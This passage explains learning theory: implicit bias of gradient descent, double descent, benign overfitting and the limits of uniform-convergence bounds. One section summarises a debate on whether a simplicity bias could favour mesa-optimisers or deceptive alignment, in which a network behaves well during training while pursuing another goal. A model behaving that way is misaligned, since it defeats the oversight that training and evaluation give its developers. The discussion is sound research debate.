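Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. A rule fits it if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all work. But they give different predictions for other inputs, such as 10, 5 and 0 for the input (2, −1).

At each step, gradient descent on half the squared error adds a multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights. The multiple is the step size times the shortfall, 5 − (w₁ + 2w₂). From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the shortfall is 5 and the weights move to (0.5, 1). The shortfall is then 2.5, and the weights move to (0.75, 1.5). The shortfall halves at every step, so the weights approach (1, 2).

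This solution has length √5, or about 2.24, and every other solution is longer. But if the weights start at (5, 0), there is no shortfall, so they stay there. If they start at (2, −1), they end at (3, 1).

The same thing happens with any number of examples. Each update adds some multiple of each training input, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of the training inputs. Let w be a perfect fit of this kind and v any other perfect fit. Both make the same predictions on the sample, so their difference u = v − w satisfies u·x = 0 for every training input x. Since w is a combination of those inputs, u·w = 0 too. By Pythagoras, |v|² = |w|² + |u|², so v is longer than w.

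Gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, therefore returns the shortest perfect fit, or minimum-norm solution. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and no input is a combination of the others, the solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where y lists the labels. From any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to that point.

The objective contains no penalty on length. The designer fixes the preference by choosing the starting point, the algorithm and, as with the largest-margin rule, the units of the inputs. Measuring the second input in units ten times smaller would change the solution from (1, 2) to about (0.01, 2.49) in the original units. Lavie and colleagues varied the scale of their Legendre polynomials and found that the scale had no effect when there were fewer polynomials than examples, because there is then only one best fit.

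### Double descent

Textbooks usually describe true risk as a U-shaped function of the number of parameters. It falls while the class gains useful rules and rises once the learner begins to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) followed the curve past the point where the rule fits the sample exactly. They found that risk falls again, and named the whole pattern double descent.

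In one experiment they used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They converted each image into N random features, which were waves of randomly chosen frequency, and fitted only the weights on those features. When several sets of weights fit equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As N grew, the error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the rule was useless for classification. With more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve.

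At the peak, the number of weights equals the number of examples, so there is only one perfect fit. Adding a feature can't increase the smallest norm among the perfect fits, because every earlier fit is still available with a weight of zero on the new feature. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points, the norm, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. They describe choosing the smoothest function that fits as a form of Occam's razor, and on this account a larger hypothesis class can lead to a simpler rule.

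A standard calculation explains the peak. The table assumes 100 examples, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, label noise of variance 1 and a true rule of length 1. Under these assumptions, the risk of always predicting 0 is 1 above the lowest possible risk.

| Number of inputs | Risk added by fitting noise | Risk added by missing the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
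| 90 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Beyond 100 inputs, the learner can spread the noise over more and more weights, so the noise adds less error. But the shortest fit also omits any part of the true rule that is perpendicular to all the training examples. With 1,000 inputs, that part is 90% of the rule, and the total error of 1.01 is no better than always predicting 0. The digits presumably did better because their labels depend mostly on a few directions in which images vary a lot.

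The peak is also avoidable. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, which keeps it from fitting the data exactly. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) cites a proof by Trevor Hastie and colleagues that double descent disappears when the penalty is optimally strong. It also lists studies going back to the 1980s in which the peak appeared.

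### When fitting noise does little harm

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the shortest perfect fit to noisy labels predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. The answer depends mainly on the spectrum of the data, which is the list of variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs along perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which they vary most.

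Suppose there are 1,000 examples whose inputs have variance 1 in each of 10 strong directions and variance 0.0005 in each of 100,000 weak ones. The labels depend on the strong directions plus noise. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 50 and is nearly perpendicular to the weak part of every other input, so the weights can store each example's noise in a direction that almost no other example shares. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all these directions, so the stored noise adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the risk.

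The weak directions also act much like an explicit penalty on the weights in the strong directions. There, the shortest perfect fit has almost the same weights as ridge regression with a penalty of 50 times the weights' squared length. This shrinks those weights by about 5%, and the error in estimating them adds roughly another 1% of the noise variance.

For the general result, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks of the directions that remain after the first k:

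r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times the sample size n. Provided k* is small enough compared with n, the risk added by noise is, up to constant factors, the noise variance times

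k*/n + n/R_{k*}.

In the example, k* is 10 and the sum is 0.01 + 0.01. A third ratio, r₀/n, which is 0.06 here, must also be small, or the fit will lose too much of the true rule. Overfitting is benign if all three ratios go to zero as the sample grows.

Fitting the noise does harm when the variances fall too fast. If λ_k = 1/k², then r_k is about k, so k* is proportional to n and the noise adds at least a fixed share of its variance to the error at every sample size. With infinitely many directions and a fixed spectrum, overfitting is benign only if the variances fall at a very particular rate. For variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), α must be exactly 1 and β must exceed 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve in finitely many dimensions, provided they far outnumber the examples. Even an exponentially falling spectrum then works if every direction has a little extra variance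 and the total extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

Tempered overfitting is a middle case, in which the rule is roughly right but the noise clearly hurts it. The image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels seem to be an example, since their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't apply directly even to very wide networks that behave almost linearly, because it assumes the inputs have independent components. They also analyse the minimum-norm solution directly, whereas *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives benign overfitting from a bound on all low-norm perfect fits.

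### Counting effective parameters

The second descent looks paradoxical only if we measure complexity by the number of parameters. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the horizontal axis of the double descent plot combines two quantities in regression, decision trees and boosting.

Trees are the clearest case. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. When it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees. Adding leaves alone makes test error follow an ordinary U-shaped curve or fall steadily, and adding trees alone makes it fall. The peak appears where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

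In regression the switch is less obvious. With more features than the n training examples, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n directions found from the inputs without using the labels. Additional features improve those directions but don't increase the number of fitted weights. Curth and colleagues varied the number of directions separately from the number of surplus features, and could move the peak, remove it or produce several.

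Curth and colleagues then counted effective parameters. All these learners predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + s_n(x)y_n. The effective number of parameters is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + s_n(x)² over a chosen set of inputs. A learner that averages the labels of the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. For a rule that fits the sample exactly, the count on the training inputs is n, because each prediction repeats one label. On new inputs it can be much lower, about 19 in the example with 100,010 directions and 1,000 examples. When they plotted test error against the count on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

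This works partly by construction. If the weights s_i(x) don't depend on the labels, noise of variance σ² adds exactly σ²/n times this count to the risk, so the count is the table's noise column rescaled. The count would also fail the random-label test, because the weights in linear regression depend only on the inputs, which makes the count 19 whether the labels are true or random.

The norm passes that test. If the true rule in the example has length 1 and the labels contain no noise, the shortest fit has length at most 1. Fitting random labels with the same variance takes a length of about 4.5. Effective parameters measure how sensitive the learner is to noise, while the norm also depends on how well the labels align with the directions in which the data vary most. Curth and colleagues restrict their conclusion to methods other than deep learning.

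### A Bayesian reading

In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) attribute the second descent to the prior on the weights. The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 shows how a prior can lead to the minimum-norm solution. Suppose a Bayesian starts with independent normal distributions for w₁ and w₂, both centred on 0 with the same variance, and then learns that the equation holds exactly. The average of the remaining possibilities is (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. If the variance for w₁ had been 100 times larger, the average would be about (4.81, 0.10).

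Bayesians also compare whole classes, which tends to favour small ones. For example, there are 10,201 arithmetic progressions whose starting value and step are whole numbers from −50 to 50, and only one fits the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. With equal prior probabilities, the class gives the data a probability of about 0.0001. Some cubic curve also fits, but a class of cubics spreads its probability over far more possibilities, so it will usually give these data a lower probability. Polson and Sokolov see no conflict between this form of Occam's razor and the second descent. A large class may give the data a lower probability than a small one and still predict well, because the prior on its weights constrains it. They argue that the VC dimension doesn't capture this because it doesn't depend on the prior.

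The paper's illustration computes the probability of 20 observations under polynomials of different degrees. It does not produce a risk curve with two descents, so the paper offers an interpretation more than a test. A Bayesian who expects noise also doesn't usually fit the labels exactly. With Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is a ridge regression, whose risk curve has no peak when the regularization strength is right. From this point of view, the peak comes from treating noisy labels as exact.

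### Are larger networks simpler?

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub, drew a more general conclusion. Among networks with zero training error on the same data, larger ones predict better. Since they all fit the data equally well, the improvement must come from the implicit bias of training. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, larger networks that fit perfectly are simpler than smaller ones. Hubinger was arguing against the idea that implicit bias stops mattering as networks and datasets grow.

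Hubinger's earlier post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, connected this bias to the risk of mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. A search procedure is a compact way to produce many different behaviours, so a bias towards simplicity might favour it. The bias might also favour a goal that is simpler than the intended one but matches it during training. Hubinger thought it could even favour deceptive alignment, where a network behaves well in training as a means to a different goal.

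Commenters questioned nearly every step of this argument. One, samsamoa, pointed out that double descent disappears if training stops when performance on held-out data stops improving, as is usual in practice. Hubinger agreed, but replied that double descent still suggests that larger networks have better implicit biases, besides being able to fit larger datasets. Samsamoa objected to the idea of a sharp change, in which a larger class helps up to the peak and a better bias helps after it. Samsamoa thought both improve performance smoothly across all sizes.

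Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, reversed the argument, reasoning that because larger networks are more complex, something strange must be happening in double descent. Shah accepted that double descent was real in some situations, but not in most realistic ones. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data exactly. The language models described earlier support this expectation, since they have about 500 training tokens for each bit they can store.

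John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or having a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Penalising the squared length of the weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. The case for mesa-optimisers depends on short descriptions, so a bias towards smoothness would not support it. Search procedures and the functions that training finds may also be different functions, even if both are compressible.

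Hubinger's claim holds for regression when simplicity means low norm, because adding features can lower the minimum norm of a perfect fit but never raise it. Regression also supports Maxwell's objection. The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has the solution (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input, but gradient descent from zero returns (1, 2), which has a lower norm and uses both inputs.

### Lower rank without a lower norm

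Length is one example of a norm, which is any measure of size that doubles when all the weights double and for which the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Many researchers hoped that training always minimises some norm, perhaps a different one for each kind of network. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) disproved this for matrix factorisation, one of the simplest settings beyond linear regression.

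The learner has to complete a two-by-two table. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry, u, is unknown. If gradient descent adjusts the four entries directly from zero, u stays at 0 because it doesn't affect the training error. The result is the completion with the smallest Euclidean norm.

Razin and Cohen instead wrote the table as a product of two or more matrices, as in a network whose units simply add up their inputs, and studied gradient descent on the factors with infinitely small steps. The determinant of the product (top left times bottom right, minus top right times bottom left) never changes sign during this training. With common random starting values, it is positive half the time. But every exact solution has a determinant of −1, so when the determinant starts positive, training can only approach a perfect fit by keeping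 the bottom right entry slightly above 0 and making u enormous. When the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the other two known entries are close to 1, u must be above roughly 100. As the training error goes to zero, u goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the table.

The rank, or number of independent rows, falls in an approximate sense. Every exact completion has rank 2, but one with a large u is very close to a table of rank 1. The table's two singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in two perpendicular directions. They are both 1 at u = 0, and about 10.1 and 0.1 at u = 10.

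The result holds even when no quantity goes to infinity. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats the argument with a small nonzero entry in place of the 0. If that entry is 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, u must end at 100 or more, while the completion of least length still has u = 0.

Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank may better describe the tables that training tends to produce, and in experiments they found a similar tendency in some nonlinear networks. Both ways of training the table use the same hypothesis class, data and measure of error. They differ only in how the designer wrote the table as a function of the weights, and that was enough to change which kind of simple table training tends to produce.

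### Looking for the hidden penalty

If we can't identify the preference from theory in advance, we may be able to estimate it from a trained network. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that training often stops where the gradient of the training loss is not zero. They treat the remaining gradient as if a hidden penalty were balancing it, and look for the penalty that fits best.

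The method recovered penalties deliberately added to a network, except very weak or very strong ones. In linear regression with 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, it also recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping, a penalty that fades as training continues.

It was less successful with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Researchers often compare dropout to a penalty on the squared length of the weights, but Rudoler and colleagues found that such a penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient in networks trained on MNIST. When they retrained the networks with the estimated penalty in place of dropout, test performance did not match the original.

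An estimate based only on the final weights also fails at a perfect fit, where the gradient is zero. For the weights (1, 2), it would show no penalty, even though gradient descent selected them over infinitely many alternatives.

### When the shortest fit is too short

The minimum-norm solution can predict badly even without noise. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) consider inputs with one informative coordinate of variance γ and d irrelevant coordinates of variance 1. The label is the informative coordinate divided by √γ. The learner doesn't know which direction is informative, and its weight vector is a linear combination of the training inputs, as in gradient descent from zero.

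With γ = 100 and d = 1,000, suppose the learner trains on a single example. Its informative coordinate is 10, its irrelevant part has squared length 1,000, and its label is 1. The learner's weights are a multiple of this input. A multiple of 1/1,100 fits the label exactly and gives a risk of 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. A multiple ten times larger gives the lowest risk, 0.09, but predicts 10 for the training example, a squared error of 81.

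Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting. Most of the training input's length comes from irrelevant coordinates, so a rule that fits the label exactly gives the informative coordinate too little weight. The larger multiple corrects this. The irrelevant part contributes fully to the prediction on the training input, but it does little damage on a new input because it is nearly perpendicular to that input.

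The perfect fit has weights of length 0.03, the true rule 0.10, and the best rule available to the learner 0.30. Preferring short weights or low training error therefore favors the perfect fit over better rules here. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with large steps can reach the better rules, although training error may rise along the way.

The example is artificial, with irrelevant parts that are exactly perpendicular and equally long, but Ranade and Sahai report that the effect persists when training and test inputs come from the same normal distribution. More data eventually remove the problem. With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, the best combination of training inputs reaches a risk of about 0.25 after 15 examples, while the perfect fit needs about 500. Bartlett and colleagues' condition that r₀ be small compared with the sample size gives the same scale, since r₀ is 501 for these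 data.

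## Testing uniform convergence on only the rules that training returns

The random-label experiments ruled out guarantees based on the class of all rules that training can reach on any data. A smaller class that contains only the rules training returns on typical samples from a given source might still work.

This test works for Learners A and B. If the source labels strings by their first bit, Learner A almost always returns "first bit", so its class shrinks to one rule, which has no gap between training error and true risk. Learner B's class shrinks to tables that each fit their own sample perfectly but have a true risk of about 0.41, so a uniform bound for it can't be below about 0.41.

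Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define the tightest possible uniform convergence bound for a learner. They discard some of the possible training sets, with total probability at most δ, and collect the rules that training returns on the rest. The bound is the largest gap between the true risk of any of these rules and its error on any of the remaining training sets, where the discarded sets are chosen to make this gap as small as possible. They found learners with a tiny true risk for which this bound is close to 100%.

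### One signal and a million noise coordinates

Their simplest example is a linear rule. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1. The first coordinate of each input is the signal, 0.063 times y. The other million coordinates are random noise, unrelated to the label, and their squares sum to about 32. A rule that used only the first coordinate would always be right.

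The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds yx to the weights for every training example. The 1,000 contributions to the signal weight all have the same sign and add up to about 63. The noise weights are the sum of each example's noise multiplied by its label.

The rule labels an input correctly if its score, y(w·x), is positive. The table shows what contributes to the score.

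| Input | Signal | Noise of the same example | Noise of the other examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | none | about ±1 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | 32 | about ±1 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about ±1 | about −28 |

A new input's noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise stored in the weights, so the signal determines the predicted label. The rule makes no errors on the training set and mislabels about 4 in 100,000 new inputs.

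The last row describes the altered sample, which keeps every signal and label from the training sample but multiplies every noise coordinate by −1. The rule gets all 1,000 of these examples wrong because the noise in each one points in the opposite direction to the noise the learner stored from the original example.

The noise is symmetric around zero, so the altered sample is exactly as likely as the original and we can't dismiss it as atypical. With δ at 5%, the discarded samples include the original at most 5% of the time and its altered version at most 5%. Allowing for the rare samples on which training goes wrong, at least 80% of samples remain in the collection together with their altered versions. For each of these, the learned rule has a true risk near 0 but an error of 100% on the altered sample, which the bound must cover. The bound is therefore close to 100%, whichever samples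 we discard.

Giving each rule its own bound doesn't help, because nearly every rule has its own altered sample. A margin bound doesn't help either. The weights have length 190, so the rule's margin γ is 36/190, or about 0.19, and R²/γ² is about 890. This ratio is always about 0.89 times the number of examples, so more data don't improve the bound.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden ReLUs to tell which sphere a point came from. They used m training examples, with m between 4,096 and 65,536, and stopped once the network classified 99% of them correctly by a margin of 10. Its error on new points fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

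They altered the sample by moving every training point straight onto the other sphere and swapping its label. The altered sample is again as likely as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 training points. Each moved point is only 0.1 from its original position, while a new point is typically more than 1 from every training point. Plots show that the network's decision boundary bends around the training points, which puts the nearest points on the other sphere in the wrong class.

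Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training data. The fluctuations hardly affect predictions but are complex enough to prevent uniform convergence.

The effect depends on the details of the task. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the new points and the altered sample perfectly, so the argument no longer applied. The effect is also weaker when the network is small compared with the amount of data.

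Nagarajan and Kolter had turned to these examples after testing published bounds, including Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's spectral margin bound, on five-layer networks trained to read MNIST digits. Training updated the weights after every example. As the training set size m grew, test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 because they depend on weight norms that grow with the data. Four times as much data would reduce the test error by 45% and multiply the bounds by at least 2.5. When each update used 32 examples, the bounds fell, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error.

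### Good rules that look bad

Every rule in Nagarajan and Kolter's class has low true risk, and the bound is large only because each rule does badly on some typical sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that a designer who wants to guarantee good predictions worries about the opposite case, where a bad rule does well on the training sample. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far true risk can exceed training error, would be tiny here.

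Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but say that existing proofs limit the gap in both directions and that nobody has an easy way to make them one-sided. So no two-sided uniform bound can be small for this learner, however we choose the class. The theorem doesn't show that good and bad rules are hard to tell apart, since the class contains no bad ones.

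The theorem is also consistent with the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning on every source and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular source.

### Bounding a nearby rule

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep uniform convergence but apply it to a different rule. They pair the learned rule h with a surrogate q, which exists only for the proof, and split the average gap into three parts:

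gap of h = (risk of h − risk of q) + (gap of q) + (training error of q − training error of h).

Uniform convergence only needs to bound the middle part. The surrogate can fit the training data slightly worse than h if its own gap is easier to control.

One of their examples resembles the Boolean learners. In a version with strings of 41 bits, each string's label depends on whether most of its bits are 0. The learner returns a rule that is wrong only on the complements of its training strings, which are those strings with every bit flipped. With 1,000 examples, the rule's true risk is below one in a billion. But the complements, with their correct labels, form a sample that is just as likely as the training sample, and the rule almost always gets every label in it wrong.

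The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training string. Each time it labels a new string, it fills in the missing bits at random and applies the rule that the learner would return on the refilled sample. It has the same average true risk as the original rule, but it errs on a given complement only if the random bits match the discarded ones, which happens with probability about 2^−k. With k = 20, Negrea and colleagues' bound on the original rule's average gap is about 0.7%. This is far above the true gap but still informative, whereas direct uniform convergence gives a bound of almost 100%.

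The choice of k determines how much information about the sample the surrogate retains. If it retains all of it, the surrogate is the original rule and the problem returns. If the surrogate is independent of the sample, its training error and true risk trivially agree on average. As Negrea and colleagues note, both extremes are tautologies, and a useful surrogate must lie between them.

For minimum-norm regression, their surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the training labels with the noise removed. Its gap shrinks to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting. They argue that the original proof of benign overfitting already relied on this surrogate implicitly. Uniform convergence explains only part of the result, because a separate calculation is still needed to show that fitting the noise does little harm.

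### Only the rules that fit the sample

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) instead restricts which pairs of rules and samples a bound must cover. It studies regression with a few useful inputs and very many weak "junk" inputs, much like the earlier example of benign overfitting.

They first show that ordinary uniform convergence fails here too. If we allow all rules no longer than the shortest perfect fit, the largest gap between training error and true risk grows without limit as the sample grows. Uniform convergence still fails if we allow only the rules that training returns on typical samples, because we can reverse the junk inputs as before. In the simplest case, where no input is useful, a rule that predicts y on a training example predicts −y on the altered one, whose label is still y. Its squared error there is (2y)², which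 averages four times the noise variance. The true risk is close to the noise variance, so no two-sided bound can be below three times the noise variance.

A bound that covers only rules with zero training error avoids the problem, because the rule does not fit the altered sample. The counting proof for Occam algorithms also bounded the true risk only of rules that fit every example. Zhou and colleagues show that, in the limit of large samples, any perfect fit whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible has a true risk of at most α² times the noise variance. A perfect fit with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a true risk at most 21% above the best possible. Neither a low norm nor a perfect fit is enough alone to guarantee this.

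*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* extends this to regression with any normally distributed inputs. If B is an upper limit on the length of the weights, and V is the total variance of the weak directions, the true risk of every perfect fit within the limit is at most about

B²V/m.

Suppose the true rule has length 1 and the noise has variance 1 in the earlier regression example, which had 1,000 training examples and weak directions with a total variance of 50. The shortest perfect fit then has a squared length of about 21, so the formula gives about 1.05. The actual risk is about 1.02, and no rule can have a risk below 1. But the theorem multiplies the formula by a correction factor, and the proof shows only that the constant in this factor is at most 66. If the constant is 66, the theorem applies only to samples of more than 100,000 examples.

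The same method works for other norms, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values. It also covers fits that are only approximately the shortest, such as those gradient descent reaches when it starts near zero.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that norm and margin bounds do not connect an individual rule's simplicity to its true risk, because the norm is used to pick out a class and uniform convergence is then proved over that class. This is also true of the two regression results. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that such bounds are typically vacuous for rules that fit noisy data perfectly, since the gap between training error and true risk can never be smaller than the noise level. The regression results show that this second objection is too strong, because a bound close to the noise level guarantees that the rule is nearly as good as any rule could be, even though the bound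 doesn't shrink to zero.

### When the rule and the sample size are not enough

Bartlett and Long's own theorem also concerns minimum-norm regression, but it isn't limited to uniform convergence. It covers any upper bound on the excess risk (the risk above the best possible) that depends only on the returned rule, the sample size m and δ, holds for a broad set of sources, and doesn't get much worse with slightly more data. For any such bound, there are sources on which the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√m, while for most sample sizes the bound is above a fixed constant at least half the time.

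The proof compares two kinds of data source that lead training to the same rules. The first draws inputs from a continuous distribution in very many dimensions, where overfitting is benign and no input repeats. The second draws inputs from a finite list sampled from that same distribution.

Suppose the list has 1,000 inputs and the learner draws 1,000 examples from it. About 368 inputs appear exactly once, 264 appear more than once and 368 never appear. At each input that appears once, the rule repeats its noisy label. When that input comes up again with fresh noise, the rule's average squared error is twice the noise variance, while the lowest possible error is the noise variance itself. The excess risk is therefore at least 0.37 times the noise variance.

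When an input appears more than once, the minimum-norm rule fits the average of its labels. The learner would return the same rule from a sample containing each of the 632 distinct inputs once, with its average label. A continuous source with suitably adjusted label noise produces such samples with the same probabilities. Since we can't tell from the rule whether future inputs will repeat old ones, a bound based only on the rule and the sample size has to be large enough for inputs drawn from the list, which makes it much too large for the continuous source.

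*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* notes that it avoids this result because it uses the training error. With the finite list, some inputs appear with two different labels, and no rule can fit both. The training error is then about 0.37 times the noise variance, so a guarantee for perfect fits does not apply. The theorem also assumes normally distributed inputs, which rules out the finite list.

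### Stability

Other measures take the learning algorithm itself as their starting point. In *Stability and Generalization* (2002), Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff derive a bound from uniform stability, one of the measures that fail the random-label test. A learner has uniform stability β if removing one example from any sample never changes the loss on any input by more than β. For losses between 0 and 1, the true risk is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most the training error plus

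2β + (4mβ + 1)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The bound is useful if β shrinks roughly as 1/m. With 10,000 examples, β = 1/10,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.06. Regression with a penalty of λ|w|² meets this condition because β is at most a constant divided by λm. But that limit on β becomes useless as λ goes to zero, which is when the regression solution approaches the minimum-norm solution.

Uniform stability doesn't distinguish Learner A from Learner B. A yes-or-no rule has a loss of either 0 or 1 on each input, so β can only be 0 or 1 for a deterministic learner. It is 0 only if the learner ignores its data, so both learners have β = 1. For Learner B, removing the only copy of a string that begins with 1 changes its answer on that string. For Learner A, a single example decides between "first bit" and "second bit" in some unusual samples.

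An averaged version of stability does distinguish Learner A from Learner B. It measures how much the loss on a training example rises when we replace that example with a fresh one and retrain. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that the average rise, over samples and examples, equals the average gap between true risk and training error. When the source labels strings by their first bit, the average rise is practically 0 for Learner A and 0.41 for Learner B, because the replaced string is usually missing from Learner B's new table and half of all strings begin with 1.

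Averaged stability also gives the right answer in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Replacing a training example lowers its score from about 36 to about 4, which is still positive. They suggest stability as a promising alternative to uniform convergence. But since the average rise equals the average gap, calculating the rise is no easier than calculating the gap. A useful proof has to show that the learner is stable on the source in question, which usually requires some assumption about the source.

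### Information about the sample

Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, ask instead how much the returned rule reveals about the sample. They measure this by the mutual information I(S; h) between the sample S and the rule h. It is zero if the two are independent, and for a learner that involves no randomness it equals the uncertainty about which rule training will return. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that the average gap is at most

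√(I(S; h)/(2m)),

with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

On the first-bit source, Learner A almost always returns the same rule, so the rule contains almost no information about the sample and the bound is close to 0. Learner B's table shows which strings beginning with 1 were in the sample, which is about 239 nats of information. With 200 examples, the bound is √(239/400), or about 0.77. This is well above the actual gap of 0.41, but the measure still ranks the two learners correctly.

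Unlike the VC dimension, mutual information depends on the source. If the source labelled strings from a coin-toss table, and Learner A had a true risk of 0.41 on it, the theorem implies that the mutual information between the sample and Learner A's rule would be at least 67 nats. On the first-bit source, mutual information is small for the simple rule only because nearly every sample leads to that rule. It would be 0 for a learner that always returned the same table, however complicated.

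The mutual information between the sample and the learned weights is also not a useful measure for many ordinary learners. It can be infinite when the inputs are continuous and the learner is deterministic. This happens in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, even though the learned rule predicts almost perfectly. Adding random noise to the weights makes the mutual information finite but changes the learner.

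### When no bound can be tight

A bound may be valid for every source and still be far too high for some. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Thomas Weinberger prove that, in an overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the sample and the returned rule can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every learner and every source.

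Suppose a learner for 10-bit strings always returns one particular table of labels, chosen in advance by coin tosses, and the source labels strings by that same table. The true risk is 0. A second learner picks at random from all the tables that fit its 200 examples, and its source uses a separate coin-toss table. The true risk is then about 0.41. Over all possible coin tosses, each pair of sample and returned table has the same probability in both cases. A bound calculated only from the sample and table must be at least about 0.41 to hold in the second case, so it is typically too high by that amount in the first.

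Under this result, a bound can be tight for some learners and sources. For example, a bound based on formula length is tight for Learner A when the source follows the first bit, but it can't also be tight for the learner with the lucky coin-toss table.

Bounds that also depend on the learning algorithm, as stability bounds do, can be tight for some learners. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a learner does well on certain kinds of data distribution, no bound can be tight for it across all distributions.

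A parity rule, for example, picks some of the ten bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. There are 1,024 such rules, one for each choice of bits. Suppose a learner receives ten strings that are independent, meaning that none is a bit-by-bit sum of others. Then exactly one parity rule fits the sample, whatever the labels are, and the learner returns it.

The learner's true risk is 0 if the source follows a parity rule, because the learner has found that rule, and about 0.50 if the source follows a coin-toss table. When someone picks the parity rule at random, the labels of the ten strings look like coin tosses in both cases, so even a person who knows the algorithm, the sample and the returned rule has no evidence about which case applies. Thirty examples would provide plenty of evidence, because some parity rule would fit coin-toss labels by luck only about once in a million samples.

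A 2024 sequel by Gastpar and colleagues, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, shows that some inductive biases make a learner too unstable for a tight bound to exist, and that learners whose loss is stable enough do have tight bounds. The parity learner is highly unstable because changing one of the ten labels makes it return a different parity rule, and any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings.

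*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* acknowledges that how far these theorems apply to published bounds for large neural networks is open to debate. Some real problems may not meet its definition of overparameterised, and some bounds already rely on assumptions about the source. The paper recommends that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised learners state such assumptions explicitly.

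## Randomly drawn networks: simplicity without an optimiser

In linear regression and large-margin classification, gradient descent selects the simple rule. This selection may matter less in a neural network, because most settings of the weights might already produce simple rules. One way to check is to set the weights at random, without training, and see whether the resulting rules are simple.

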